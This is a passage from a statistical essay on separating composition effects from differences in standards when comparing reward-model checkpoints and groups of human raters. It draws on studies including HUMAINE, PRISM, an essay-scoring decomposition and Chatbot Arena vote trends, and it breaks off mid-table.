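A simpler remedy fixes the offsets by convention. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, wanted to combine the scores of several reward models, but a median or minimum is meaningless if each model has its own offsets. They therefore penalized the square of the sum of the two scores in each training pair, which pulls the pair's average towards zero. (Their printed formula adds the penalty to an objective that training maximizes, when it should subtract it.)

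This convention ties zero to the quality of the training answers. A checkpoint trained on newer, better answers would tend to give the same answer a lower score than an earlier checkpoint did, even if both ranked all answers in the same order. In a decomposition, the lower score would look like a stricter standard.

### Win shares against fixed answers

A safer outcome for the decomposition is the chance that an answer beats a fixed reference answer $y^{\text{ref}}$ to the same prompt, according to checkpoint $k$:

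$$w_k(x,y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left[r_k(x,y) - r_k(x,y^{\text{ref}})\right]}}$$

The constant cancels within the brackets. In the example, both checkpoints give the coding answer a win share of 73% and the advice answer 38%. The average for both checkpoints is 55% when half of the prompts are about coding and 41% when a tenth are. The false standards effect disappears, while the 14-point drop between the two mixes remains as a composition effect.

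Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, use the logarithm of this quantity as the training reward. For harmlessness, their references are variations of "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they sample 64 answers to each prompt and use the 85th percentile of the rewards as the reference. A percentile is less suitable for comparing two checkpoints, because both should score the same reference answers and each might place a different answer at that percentile.

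The references also determine which differences are visible. If one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%, their scores are 2.3 points apart but their win shares differ by less than one percentage point. A weak reference therefore hides differences between good answers. Reporting results separately for several references of different quality would reveal this. Even so, a win share can't show whether a checkpoint has lowered its scores for the answer and the reference by the same amount.

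Averaging the margins $r_k(x,y) - r_k(x,y^{\text{ref}})$ would also remove the offsets, but it would keep each model's units. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) warns that average margins are not comparable across reward models, because their scale depends on the training objective, and reports accuracy and log-odds instead. *DARC* (2026) removes both offset and scale by subtracting the average score of all candidate answers to a prompt and dividing by their standard deviation. This helps when combining several scorers to choose between candidates, but it can't explain a gap in averages over those same candidates, because it makes every scorer's average zero.

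### Measuring whether preferences differ at all

Before breaking down a score gap between two checkpoints, an analyst can check whether their preferences differ. The distance between their raw scores is a poor test. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that multiplying every reward by a large constant creates a large distance without changing which behaviour ranks higher. Two reward functions with tiny values of opposite sign are close together but rank behaviours in opposite orders.

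*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced EPIC, a distance that removes offsets from two reward functions and then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the remaining values. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for perfect agreement and 1 for perfect opposition. EPIC was designed for tasks with many steps, but when the task is a single answer to a prompt, the offsets reduce to one constant per prompt.

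In the example, the two checkpoints have the same preferences on both prompts, even though their raw scores have a correlation of −0.10. After we subtract each prompt's average, both checkpoints' scores are +0.5 for the coding answer and −0.5 for its reference, and −0.25 for the advice answer and +0.25 for its reference. The correlation is now 1 and the distance is 0, so the gap in average reward can't come from different preferences.

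Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove that their distances give upper and lower bounds on how much an agent could lose by optimizing one reward function when the other is correct. They show that EPIC lacks this guarantee under their definition of loss. None of these distances has a sign or divides a gap into parts, so they can only show whether there is a difference in preferences to explain. When an LLM judge changes version, the scale can fail in other ways. Zhang and Yang (2026) classify these in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* as changes of origin, order and resolution.

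### Noisy voting or different tastes

Win rates from human votes have no arbitrary offset, but they depend on how predictably people vote as well as on what they like. Suppose a rater in group $g$ prefers answer 1 when

$$\beta_g^{\top}\Delta x + \sigma_g\,\varepsilon > 0$$

where $\Delta x$ is the difference between the two answers' features, $\beta_g$ holds the weights the group gives them, $\varepsilon$ is random noise with a standard logistic distribution, and $\sigma_g$ is the amount of noise. The chance that answer 1 wins is then

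$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta_g^{\top}\Delta x / \sigma_g}}$$

Only the ratio $\beta_g/\sigma_g$ appears in this formula, so votes can't determine the weights and the noise separately.

Suppose both groups give accuracy a weight of 1.0 and brevity a weight of 0.5, but B's votes are twice as noisy. The fitted coefficients are then (1.0, 0.5) for A and (0.5, 0.25) for B. An answer one unit more accurate than its rival, and equally brief, wins 73% of A's votes and 62% of B's. Since both groups judged the same pairs, the decomposition assigns this 11-point gap to standards, which an analyst could easily read as A caring more about accuracy. An answer one unit less accurate wins 27% of A's votes and 38% of B's, so B appears harsher towards good answers and kinder to bad ones.

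The noise includes everything that affects the votes but isn't in the model. If B's raters care a lot about tone and nobody recorded it, their votes look noisier no matter how carefully they read.

Allison (1999), in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, raised this problem for sociologists, using data on when male and female biochemists became associate professors. Williams (2012), in *Comparing Logit & Probit Coefficients*, reproduces the results. The slope for the number of published articles is 0.074 for men and 0.034 for women, so an article seems to help men more than twice as much, and the difference is significant at the 5% level. But all five slopes are smaller for women, with women-to-men ratios from 0.25 to 0.86. If every true slope for women were 0.7 times the men's estimate, each of the women's estimates would be within 1.4 standard errors of its true value.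 Greater unexplained variation in women's promotions could therefore account for much of the pattern.

Allison's remedy adds a parameter for the difference in noise and assumes that at least one feature has the same true effect in both groups. The result can depend on which feature is chosen. Suppose B's coefficients were both 0.5 instead. The votes would then fit two explanations equally well. If both groups value accuracy equally, B's votes are twice as noisy as A's and B values brevity twice as much as A does. If both value brevity equally, the groups are equally noisy and B values accuracy half as much as A does.

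Either way, A would give up two units of brevity for one unit of accuracy, while B would give up only one. These rates of exchange don't depend on the noise, so they are safer to compare than the coefficients. In *Using Heterogeneous Choice Models to Compare Logit & Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, Williams (2009) warns that Allison's method "can have serious problems" and recommends a broader class of models in which noise can depend on measured characteristics.

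For data on consumers' choices, Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed a test in 1993 that compares two groups in stages:

1. Fit a separate model to each group's votes.
2. Fit a joint model in which both groups have the same weights, but one factor multiplies all of B's.
3. If the joint model fits significantly worse, conclude that the groups' relative tastes differ.
4. Otherwise, set the factor to 1 and test whether the fit gets worse, which would indicate different amounts of noise.

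If one group's coefficients are (1.0, 0.5) and the other's are (0.5, 0.25), the joint model fits perfectly with a scale factor of one half. This doesn't prove that the groups have the same tastes, because raters who care half as much about everything produce the same votes as raters with twice the noise. Davis, Burton and Kragt cite a related warning from Hess and Rose that models allowing both noise and tastes to vary may still fail to separate them. In marketing, some researchers attribute much of the variation in consumers' tastes to noise. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* compares models in which tastes, noise or both vary, using ten datasets.

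Showing raters the same pair twice helps distinguish inconsistency within raters from disagreement between them. A 62% win rate for an answer could mean that every rater chooses it 62% of the time, in which case two votes by the same person would agree only 53% of the time. It could also mean that 62% of raters always choose it and 38% never do, in which case repeated votes would always agree. In the second case, the raters are consistent but have different tastes, so calling the variation between them noise would be misleading.

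Kuha and Mills write that comparing groups in such models is "widely believed" to be a problem. How much it matters depends on the question. If a company wants to know how often its answers will win with B's raters, it can use the 62% as it is. But it has to allow for the noise to find out whether B would give up more accuracy for brevity than A would.

Noise that affects all comparisons equally brings win rates closer to 50% without changing the order of the models, so it can't explain Magistral Medium's lower rank among older participants. Ties also bring scores closer to 50%, because Petrova and colleagues count a tie as half a win. Their tie rate rises from 9.7% among the youngest participants to 12.5% among the oldest. For a model that wins 70% of the votes that are not ties, this lowers the score only from 68.1% to 67.5%.

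Noise in the training votes affects the scale of a reward model's scores. If one checkpoint were trained on A's votes and another on B's, the second would have score differences half as large, and the same answer would have win shares of 73% and 62% against the same reference. Recording only whether the answer scores higher than the reference would remove this gap between the checkpoints, but it would also discard the size of each checkpoint's score difference.

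The noise also gives reward scores their units. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues show that noiseless comparisons reveal little more than the order of the options, while noisy ones can reveal the size of the differences if the noise has exactly the assumed form. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) questions whether one form suits every prompt, because some are harder to evaluate than others. It compares the usual practice of assuming a single form to using one rating system for chess, Go and poker, and suggests letting the model learn how much the noise varies.

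### Rating scales with unknown spacing

Unlike pairwise votes, ratings of single answers record a level, but averaging them assumes that the points on the scale are equally spaced. Suppose A's raters give 40% ones and 60% threes on a three-point scale, while B's give only twos. A's mean is 2.2 and B's is 2.0. If "two" means "good, with minor faults", an analyst might reasonably value it at 2.5, since it is closer to "three" than to "one". A's mean stays at 2.2, but B's rises to 2.5, so B now scores higher than A.

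To see when this can happen, write $v_k$ for the value of the $k$th category. The difference in means depends on the share of ratings at or above each category:

$$\bar{Y}_A - \bar{Y}_B = \sum_{k \geq 2} (v_k - v_{k-1})\left[P_A(Y \geq k) - P_B(Y \geq k)\right]$$

In the example, 60% of A's ratings and all of B's are two or higher, while 60% of A's and none of B's are threes. If the categories are equally spaced, A's mean minus B's is $1 \times (-0.4) + 1 \times 0.6 = +0.2$. If the middle category is scored 2.5 instead, the difference is $1.5 \times (-0.4) + 0.5 \times 0.6 = -0.3$. Changing the spacing like this can reverse the sign unless one group has at least as large a share of ratings as the other at or above every cut-off.

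The same rule applies to the two effects. An analyst can decompose the share of ratings at or above each cut-off, using the same weights or the same linear regression each time. If an effect has the same sign at every cut-off, it has that sign for any increasing set of values. If the signs differ, the separate results are more useful than the mean. Here, A's raters are 40 percentage points less likely than B's to give at least a two but 60 points more likely to give a three.

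In 2019, the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang raised a deeper objection in a study of happiness surveys. Each category covers a range of feelings, so even a consistent difference at every cut-off doesn't determine which group is happier on average. Suppose satisfaction follows a normal distribution in each group, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Nothing in the ratings rules out a different scale on which a person at $h$ has satisfaction $e^{ch}$, for some positive $c$. This keeps everyone in the same order, but the group average becomes

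$$e^{c\mu + c^2\sigma^2/2}$$

If A has the higher mean and B the larger spread, B's average is higher whenever

$$c > \frac{2(\mu_A - \mu_B)}{\sigma_B^2 - \sigma_A^2}$$

With means of 0.5 and 0.3 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, any $c$ above 0.32 reverses the order. At that value, each step up the original scale is 38% larger than the one before, which is not an extreme assumption. If A has the larger spread, a scale that curves the other way can reverse the order. Claims about average satisfaction are therefore sensitive to the spacing of the scale. The share of answers rated satisfactory and the median rating do not depend on the spacing, although both still depend on what raters mean by each category.

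### Anchoring vignettes

Two groups can also mean different things by the same category. Gary King and colleagues proposed anchoring vignettes for this problem in 2004. Survey respondents rate their own situation and short descriptions of hypothetical people on the same scale. For preference data, all raters could score the same weak answer and the same strong answer, as well as the answers to their own prompts.

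| Rater | Weak fixed answer | Strong fixed answer | Answer to own prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| In group A | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| In group B | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The two raters' raw ratings of their own answers differ by one point. The analyst replaces each rating with its position relative to the vignettes: below the weak one, equal to it, between the two, equal to the strong one, or above it. Both raters gave their own answer the same rating as the strong vignette, so the difference disappears.

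This correction requires two assumptions. Response consistency means that people use the scale the same way for the vignettes and for their own case. This could fail if, for example, someone who has spent ten minutes trying to fix a bug holds the answer to their own question to a different standard than an answer to a stranger's. Vignette equivalence means that all groups see the same level of quality in each vignette, apart from random error.

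The second assumption is especially hard to meet for preferences. How far a person can walk is a matter of fact, but how good an answer is may not be. Suppose both groups use the scale identically, both vignettes are terse, and B's raters like terse answers one point less than A's do. B's raters would then give the vignettes 1 and 3, as in the table. If both groups gave a longer answer a 4, the method would place it level with the strong vignette for A and above it for B, creating a gap between the groups where they had agreed.

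Vignettes are also coarse. Two of them allow only five positions, and if a rater scores the weak one above the strong one, an answer scored between them has no clear position. Vignettes are easiest to defend when the quality of the fixed answers is a matter of fact, as with a correct and an incorrect solution to the same equation. Even then, they only calibrate how strictly raters mark errors, and a group could use the scale differently when judging tone.

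## Comparing two groups of raters

To compare how two groups of people judge answers, researchers can let each group rate its own conversations, show both groups the same items, or assign items to the groups at random. This choice determines whether the raw gap in scores already measures the difference in the groups' standards or must be decomposed to separate that difference from differences in what they rated.

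### Three designs

| Design | Items that the groups rate | What the raw gap contains |
|---|---|---|
| Own conversations | Different mixes | Composition and standards |
| Shared items | Identical | Standards, on the chosen items |
| Random assignment | Same mix on average | Standards, on the pool's mix, plus chance differences between the items |

When both groups rate the same items, differences between items contribute nothing to the gap, just as when two checkpoints score the same answers. When items are randomly assigned to groups instead, those differences cancel only on average. Suppose researchers draw 100 prompts for each group from a pool that is half coding and half advice. The groups' shares of coding prompts will typically differ by about seven percentage points. With A's satisfaction rates from the coding-and-advice example, that difference moves the gap by 1.4 points. With 10,000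 prompts per group, the gap typically moves by 0.14 points.

Having both groups rate the same items also makes the comparison more precise. With 1,000 independent ratings per group and satisfaction near 66%, randomly assigning different items to each group gives a standard error of 2.1 points for the gap. If the two groups' ratings of the same item correlate at 0.4, using shared items reduces the standard error to 1.6 points. Random assignment covers twice as many items for the same number of ratings, which helps if the researchers want to generalize to other prompts.

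Neither design makes the two groups of raters alike. Researchers can't assign age at random, so if the older group contains more experts, the gap on shared items includes the effect of expertise. The result also depends on which items the researchers choose, because the sign of the standards effect can change with the mix of items, as in the example. A shared set should contain enough items of each kind for analysts to reweight the results to the mix they are interested in.

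People who rate their own conversations have the advantage of knowing what they wanted from them. Researchers can keep this advantage by having the members of each group rate their own conversations and then a sample of the other group's. In the example, this would give all four averages (0.66 and 0.74 under A's standards, 0.67 and 0.63 under B's) without a statistical model. However, 0.74 and 0.67 would come from people judging strangers' conversations. To measure how much this affects the scores, the researchers could also ask some of A's members to rate other A members' conversations and compare their ratings with the original users' ratings.

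### Age differences in self-chosen conversations

Petrova and colleagues used the own-conversation design in HUMAINE, the project that found the age differences described at the start. Each participant exchanged at least three messages with two anonymous models. Both models received the same messages, so neither got an easier question.

All three authors work for Prolific, the company that recruited and paid the participants. They criticize public voting sites for relying on self-selected visitors, and Prolific would profit if developers decided they needed raters from chosen demographic groups. The authors have released their dataset, so others can check the results.

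Their statistical model gives each language model $i$ a general skill $\theta_i$, plus adjustments $u_i$ for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. In a comparison between models $i$ and $j$, the advantage of $i$ is

$$\eta = (\theta_i - \theta_j) + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\left[\left(u_i^{\text{age}} + u_i^{\text{eth}} + u_i^{\text{pol}}\right) - \left(u_j^{\text{age}} + u_j^{\text{eth}} + u_j^{\text{pol}}\right)\right]$$

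The chances of a win, a tie and a loss for $i$ are proportional to $e^{\eta}$, $\nu$ and $e^{-\eta}$, where $\nu$ sets how common ties are. The model is hierarchical, so it estimates all the adjustments together and pulls poorly supported ones towards zero.

A language model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. Ranks can exaggerate small differences in skill, because many of the lower-ranked models are statistically indistinguishable. But this affects all three comparisons, so it is unlikely to explain why the difference is largest for age.

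Ties rose more clearly with age when participants compared reasoning and task performance (from 32% to 39%) than when they compared communication style, where the rate stayed between 17% and 20%. Petrova and colleagues suggest that older people find it harder to tell models apart on usefulness, but older people may also have asked questions that both models answered equally well.

How the researchers paired the models could also contribute. They ran a separate tournament for each of the 22 demographic groups, in which an algorithm chose the pairs whose results were hardest to predict. Different groups may therefore have seen different pairs, and evenly matched models probably tie more often. Unlike the raw tie rates, the statistical model accounts for each opponent's strength, but it uses the same $\nu$ for every age group, so it can fit older participants' extra ties only by moving their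 scores for the models closer together.

#### How much topics could explain

Participants sought information in 71.5% of conversations and personal advice in 10.5%. The most common subjects were health (12.9%), sports (8.8%) and technology (8.1%). Petrova and colleagues don't break these figures down by age, so their age adjustments combine differences in taste with any effect of older people's topics, phrasing or experience with AI.

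A simple bound shows how much topics could matter. Let $d$ be the share of one group's conversations that would have to change topic for the two mixes to match. Then

$$\left|\text{composition effect}\right| \leq d \times \left(s_{\max} - s_{\min}\right), \qquad d = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x \left|p_A(x) - p_B(x)\right|$$

where $s_{\max}$ and $s_{\min}$ are the reference group's highest and lowest average scores for any topic. If 15% of conversations would have to change topic, and a model's win share varies by 20 points between topics, topics can account for at most three points of the gap in its win share. A large age gap would then have to come mostly from something else, such as taste or differences within topics.

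The released data include labels for the conversations as well as votes, so an analyst could calculate the composition effect. GPT-4.1 assigned the labels after reading whole conversations, so some labels are unsuitable as covariates. Its ratings of complexity and engagement may partly reflect the models' answers, and its rating of the user's satisfaction is nearly the same as the outcome. The subject of the conversation is a safer covariate.

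#### What census weighting changes

Petrova and colleagues weighted the demographic adjustments by census shares to produce their overall ranking. Suppose a model wins 60% of younger people's votes and 50% of older people's, and the sample contains equal numbers of each. If 60% of the population is younger, weighting raises the overall figure from 55% to 56%. The weighting corrects for the sample's composition but doesn't change the ten-point gap between the age groups.

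Weighting also leaves each group's topics unchanged, and it can't correct for differences between people in an age band who take paid online studies and those who don't. Older participants in these studies may be unusually comfortable with technology, in which case the true age difference could be larger than the estimate.

The weights treat age, ethnicity and politics separately, which is enough only if their effects are additive. Petrova and colleagues checked this with tie rates and found that interactions between pairs of traits explained 7% to 50% of the variation between demographic cells. Much of this may be sampling noise. The largest American interaction was 2.0 percentage points, but the smallest American cells had about 170 comparisons, which gives a standard error of 2.4 points at a tie rate of 11%. The largest British interaction was 8.5 points, but some British cells were very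 small, including one with only 26 comparisons and a standard error of about six points.

### Two analyses of the PRISM ratings

PRISM is another dataset of conversations on topics that participants chose themselves. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 7,960 of its English conversations, in which 1,394 people from 74 countries talked to 21 models. Participants chose an open conversation, one about their values, or one about a controversial subject, then rated two to four answers to the same message on a 100-point slider.

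PRISM has an advantage over data with one rating per conversation because an analyst can compare the scores one person gave to different answers to the same message. A hard topic or a generous rater therefore need not distort the comparison. Kyrychenko and colleagues used a Google classifier to estimate the probability that each answer showed reasoning, curiosity, toxicity and other attributes. They then regressed the logarithm of the score on these probabilities, with terms for the person, the conversation and the model.

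They tested 28 interactions between seven attributes and four traits of the rater, and five passed their threshold for strong evidence. Two of the five involved age, with people under 45 penalizing toxic answers and answers with personal stories more than older people did. When the classifier's probability of a personal story rises by ten percentage points, the change in a younger person's score is about 3% less favourable than the change in an older person's. For toxicity, the difference is about 8%.

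The paper converts its main-effect coefficients to percentages in a way that overstates the large ones. It reports that a ten-point rise in reasoning and nuance goes with a 23.8% higher score, but the coefficient of 1.217 implies 12.9%.

In the linear form of the decomposition, these interactions are differences between two groups' slopes, so they belong to the standards effect. But a slope can also depend on the type of conversation, and groups may choose different types. Kyrychenko and colleagues report the number of conversations of each type (3,093 open, 2,440 about values and 2,427 about controversies), but not which types each age group chose. Their separate regressions for each type provide a rough check on this.

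| Attribute | Slope, open | Slope, values | Slope, controversy | Under-45s minus older raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and nuance | 1.02 | 1.26 | 1.57 | +0.09 |
| Personal story | −0.80 | −0.76 | −0.83 | −0.32 |
| Toxicity | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.66 | −0.86 |

The slope for personal stories hardly varies between types, so the choice of type is unlikely to explain the age difference of −0.32. For toxicity, even if all younger people had chosen controversies and all older people open conversations, the difference in slopes would be only about −0.53. These comparisons are approximate because the slopes for toxicity have large standard errors and the pooled regression is not an exact average of the three. They also don't account for differences in topic within each type.

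Reasoning is more sensitive to the type of conversation. Its slope is 0.55 higher in controversies than in open conversations, so a group that argues about politics more often would seem to value reasoning more. The regression found that white participants gave reasoning 0.31 more weight than others did. A shift from open conversations to controversies could explain this whole gap only if white participants' share of controversies were about 55 percentage points higher. That seems implausible, but a smaller shift could explain part of the gap.

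In *HUMT DUMT*, Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) used PRISM to study whether people like answers that sound human. They measured how human a text sounds by using GPT-2, an early language model, to calculate how likely the text was to follow "He said" or "She said" rather than "It said". The answers that people preferred were about 4% less human-like than the ones they rejected. They found no significant differences in this preference by race, gender, age or familiarity with language models.

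A single measure of tone can hide preferences that offset each other, so this result need not conflict with the age difference for personal stories, which surely make an answer sound more human. In the regression by Kyrychenko and colleagues, younger people liked personal stories less but, if anything, liked answers that showed curiosity or compassion more, though the evidence for the last two differences fell short of the study's threshold. A 4% average preference is also small, so it would take a lot of data to detect whether it differs between age groups.

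Differences in topic can also affect the comparison. Among greetings, the preferred answers were about 3% more human-like than the rejected ones, although this difference was not significant. If one group opened with greetings more often, it could appear to prefer human-like language more strongly even if both groups judged every greeting and every question the same way.

### Content, style and scoring in school essays

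*Content vs. Form* applies the decomposition to 20,759 persuasive essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, which trained raters had scored from 1 to 6. Students eligible for federal assistance, whom the study classifies as having low socioeconomic status, averaged 2.98, while the others averaged 3.65. The groups here are writers, so a standards effect would mean that similar essays received different scores depending on the writer's group.

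Besides the content and style terms mentioned earlier, the split has a third term for differences in scoring. The researchers obtained the three terms as follows:

1. They trained one model to predict the human scores of high-status students' essays and another to predict those of low-status students' essays. The inputs were a numerical summary of the text, 355 measures of style, the student's characteristics and the assigned prompt.
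2. They had GPT-4o rewrite each essay at six levels of writing quality while keeping its arguments and examples. A second check by GPT-4o led them to discard up to 4% of the rewrites at each level for changing the content.
3. They scored the originals and the rewrites with the high-status model, which provides the reference standards.
4. They averaged the scores of each essay's rewrites. Every essay now appears in the same range of styles, so differences between these averages measure content.
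5. They subtracted this average from the original essay's score to measure the student's own style.

Write $c$ for a group's average content score and $r$ for its average style score, both at the high-status reference. With $H$ and $L$ for the two groups, the gap in predicted scores is

$$\underbrace{(c_H - c_L)}_{0.456} + \underbrace{(r_H - r_L)}_{0.173} + \underbrace{\text{average over } L \text{ of } \left(s_H - s_L\right)}_{0.034} = 0.663$$

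Content accounts for 69% of the gap and style for 26%, and together they make up the composition effect. The remaining 5% is the standards effect, which is the difference between the two models' scores on the same low-status essays. The high-status model scores these essays slightly higher. The two models differ slightly more on strong essays, so using the low-status model as the reference would probably make the standards effect somewhat larger.

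The 69% combines what students wrote with which prompt they were assigned. The gap ranges from 0.24 to 0.70 across the 12 prompts and averages 0.47 when weighted by each prompt's share of the essays. The other 0.19 arises because the two groups wrote on different prompts, and nearly all of it is included in the content term. Within prompts, content averages 0.28 and style 0.16, so among students who wrote on the same prompt, content explains about 59% of the gap and style about 34%. A separate layer for the assigned prompt would have kept the difference in prompts out of the content term.

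The method assumes that content and style contribute separately to a score, and that rewriting to a given level adds the same number of points in both groups. The researchers tested the second assumption by comparing how much moving between levels changed each group's scores. The changes ranged from several tenths of a point to well over a point, and differed between the groups by about a tenth of that. When GPT-4o rewrote the essays without a target level, content's share rose to 76% and style's fell to 19%, so the split depends somewhat on the chosen styles. No human scored the rewrites, so the split also depends on the scoring model judging GPT-4o's prose as the raters would have.

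An analyst could use the same technique on ratings of chatbot answers. If two groups received answers that differed in length and tone as well as substance, rewriting all the answers in several common styles would show how much of the composition effect comes from style. The analyst would have to fit the scoring model to one group's ratings, and could then collect new ratings of some rewrites from that group to check the scoring, which the essay study left to a model.

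### Reward models and groups with different prompts

A reward model can agree with one group of raters more often than with another. Researchers usually measure agreement as accuracy, the share of votes where the model scores the rater's chosen answer higher. For a fair comparison, both groups should vote on the same pairs of answers, since one group's own pairs may be easier.

Even on shared pairs, a reward model's accuracy depends on how noisily each group votes. In the earlier example of two groups with the same tastes but different noise, a model that always chose the more accurate answer would match 73% of A's votes and 62% of B's. Two members of A would agree with each other on such a pair 61% of the time, and two members of B only 53%. Reporting agreement within each group alongside the model's accuracy helps show whether the model fits B's tastes worse or B's votes are harder to predict.

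Shared pairs aren't available when groups write different prompts. Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, handled this by choosing texts they assumed to be equally good. They took 2,000 paper titles and abstracts from each of eight academic fields, including physics, economics and computer science, and treated the fields as occupational groups. Each prompt asked for an abstract for a given title, and the answer was the paper's actual abstract. They defined a fair reward model as one that gives every field the same average score.

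None of the eight reward models met this standard. For every model, the differences between fields were statistically significant overall and for at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields. Song and colleagues also concluded that better reward models are fairer, based on the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring fields as a percentage of the average score. This percentage was 12.5% and 9.8% for the two models that ranked highest on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and between 40% and 263% in magnitude for the others.

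This measure depends on where each model's scale places zero, which is arbitrary. If a model's average scores for the fields range from 1 to 3 with a mean of 2, the gap is 100%. Adding ten points to every score would reduce the gap to 17%. One model has a gap of −112%, which is possible only because its average score is negative.

The F-statistic, which compares variation between fields with variation within them, avoids this problem because shifting or stretching the whole scale does not change it. By this measure, the best models are not consistently fairer. The model ranked second on RewardBench has the smallest F-statistic of the eight (70), but the top-ranked model has the second largest (428). The claim that better models are fairer therefore depends on a measure that can change when the scale's zero point moves.

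Because one reward model scores every field by the same rule, the gap between two fields is entirely a composition effect. The model gives higher scores to the titles and abstracts common in some fields. Calling this unfair assumes that the abstracts are equally good. Five of the other seven models had field averages that correlated above 0.8 with those of the top-ranked model. The models may share a bias, but they may also be responding to real differences, such as how clearly researchers in each field write or how much a title reveals about the paper. The arbitrary offsets that reward models can add to each prompt's scores could also contribute.

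To find out whether a reward model misjudges economists' preferences, researchers would need economists' own votes. They could pair each abstract with a fixed alternative for the same title and ask both the economists and the model which is better. Because both would judge the same pairs and the results would be in the same unit, any difference in how often the original wins would be a standards effect between the economists and the model.

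## How raters' standards rose on Chatbot Arena

Groups of raters can also differ in when they vote. Visitors to Chatbot Arena in 2024 saw better models than visitors in 2023 and may have asked harder questions, so a raw comparison of the two years mixes these differences with any change in raters' standards. Chen and colleagues analyzed votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They held the models fixed, then tested whether changes in the prompts, the website or the pool of voters could explain the remaining difference.

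### Votes on unchanged models

Companies sometimes update a model without changing its name. Chen and colleagues therefore kept 33 dated versions that vendors publish as fixed, such as gpt-4-0314, and 73 models with published weights. They dropped 23 names that could refer to a changing model. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of unchanged models.

Their model of a vote assumes that a voter perceives the two answers as having quality $q_1$ and $q_2$, and accepts an answer only if it reaches a threshold $r$. The voter chooses "both are bad" when

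$$\max(q_1, q_2) < r$$

and otherwise prefers the better answer. For a fixed pair of models, "both are bad" votes become more common if $r$ rises or if perceived quality falls, whether through closer reading or harder prompts.

The main regression is

$$B_i = \alpha_{p(i)} + \beta\,t_i + x_i^{\top}\gamma + \varepsilon_i$$

where $B_i$ is 1 if vote $i$ is "both are bad" and 0 otherwise, $t_i$ is the number of months since May 2023, and $x_i$ lists any recorded features of the prompt. Each pair of models $p$ has its own intercept $\alpha_p$, called a fixed effect, which absorbs how good the two models are. The slope $\beta$ therefore measures how votes on the same pair change over time.

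Suppose voters reject both answers 10% of the time for a strong pair and 30% of the time for a weak pair. If both rates later rise by four points while the strong pair's share of the votes grows from 20% to 80%, the overall rate falls from 26% to 18%, but the regression would still show the four-point rise.

In the real data, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month; the mean share was 17.1%. The standard error is 0.18 points, more than twice what it would be without allowing for weekly events that affect all pairs. In a simpler check, the share rose for all fourteen pairs that were compared often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average.

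None of the unchanged models on the site in May 2023 was still there in August 2024, so no pair can be compared directly between the first and last months. The regression links those months through overlapping pairs, much as a price index links years in which shops sold different goods. When Chen and colleagues estimated each month separately instead of fitting a straight line, the total rise for the same pair was 17.8 points. Fifteen months at 1.71 points a month would give about 25.7, so the monthly rate overstates the rise over the whole period. The share across all votes rose by only 1.2 points between those two months, which implies that the change in models lowered it by roughly 16.6 points.

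Linking the months this way assumes that the share rises equally for every pair, in which case the choice of reference mix doesn't matter either. The data partly support this assumption. The share rose by 1.63 points a month for the weakest third of pairs, 1.76 for the middle third and 1.75 for the strongest. But the rise was only 1.10 points for the few pairs that met over at least six months, most of which were older open models.

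### Absolute and relative votes

Raters need a standard in mind to reject both answers, but not to choose a winner. Chen and colleagues therefore expected relative judgements to be more stable than absolute ones, which was the case in 2024.

| Outcome on the same pair | Change per month, whole period | Change per month, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| "Both are bad" | +1.71 | +1.91 |
| One answer wins | −1.62 | −1.96 |
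| Tie | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Stronger model's share of decisive votes | +0.13 | 0.00 |

The extra "both are bad" votes replaced decisive votes (those that named a winner), while ties hardly changed. The stronger model won about two thirds of the decisive votes throughout 2024. From January to August, "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points, while the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no clear change (95% interval for the change, −1.9 to +1.9 points).

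A higher threshold could have changed the stronger model's share of decisive votes without any change in preferences. Suppose the model wins 70% of 60 decisive votes on easy prompts and 55% of 20 on hard prompts, or 66% overall. If voters start rejecting both answers in half of the hard cases, its share rises to 68%. The flat trend therefore suggests that the comparisons that stopped being decisive were similar to the rest, or that other changes offset the difference.

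The claim of stable rankings applies only to 2024. During the first months of the study, the stronger model's share fell as far as 9.4 points below its May 2023 level, and from December 2023 it stayed between 4.1 and 6.0 points below. Only 8% of the votes come from 2023, and the earliest ones cover few models, so the fall may reflect unusual pairs. Early voters may also have become less able to tell the models apart, or some of the stronger models may have got worse.

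Rising standards can also affect a leaderboard, depending on how it counts "both are bad" votes. Chen and colleagues' ratings count each one as half a win for each model. If 70% of votes are decisive and the stronger model wins two thirds of them, its score is 61.7%. If only 56% are decisive and it still wins two thirds of them, its score falls to 59.3%, which reduces its lead from about 83 to 66 points on the Elo scale used in chess.

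A draw is doubtful evidence that two models are equally good. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied three sets of Arena votes. Draws were 37% more likely for the easiest prompts and 35% more likely for the most objective ones, but were barely related to the difference between the models' ratings. Ignoring draws when updating the ratings improved predictions of later votes in 11 of 12 tests.

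Draws made up 30–40% of those votes, so they probably include "both are bad" votes as well as ordinary ties. Combining the two could hide opposite effects, since an easy prompt may produce two good answers and a hard prompt two bad ones. In Chen and colleagues' data, voters rejected both answers less often on easy prompts. A change in the prompts could therefore explain part of the rise.

### Prompts, serving and page design

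Chen and colleagues repeated the regression with controls for the prompts and on narrower sets of votes.

| Test | Rise in "both are bad" per month |
|---|---|
| No controls | 1.71 |
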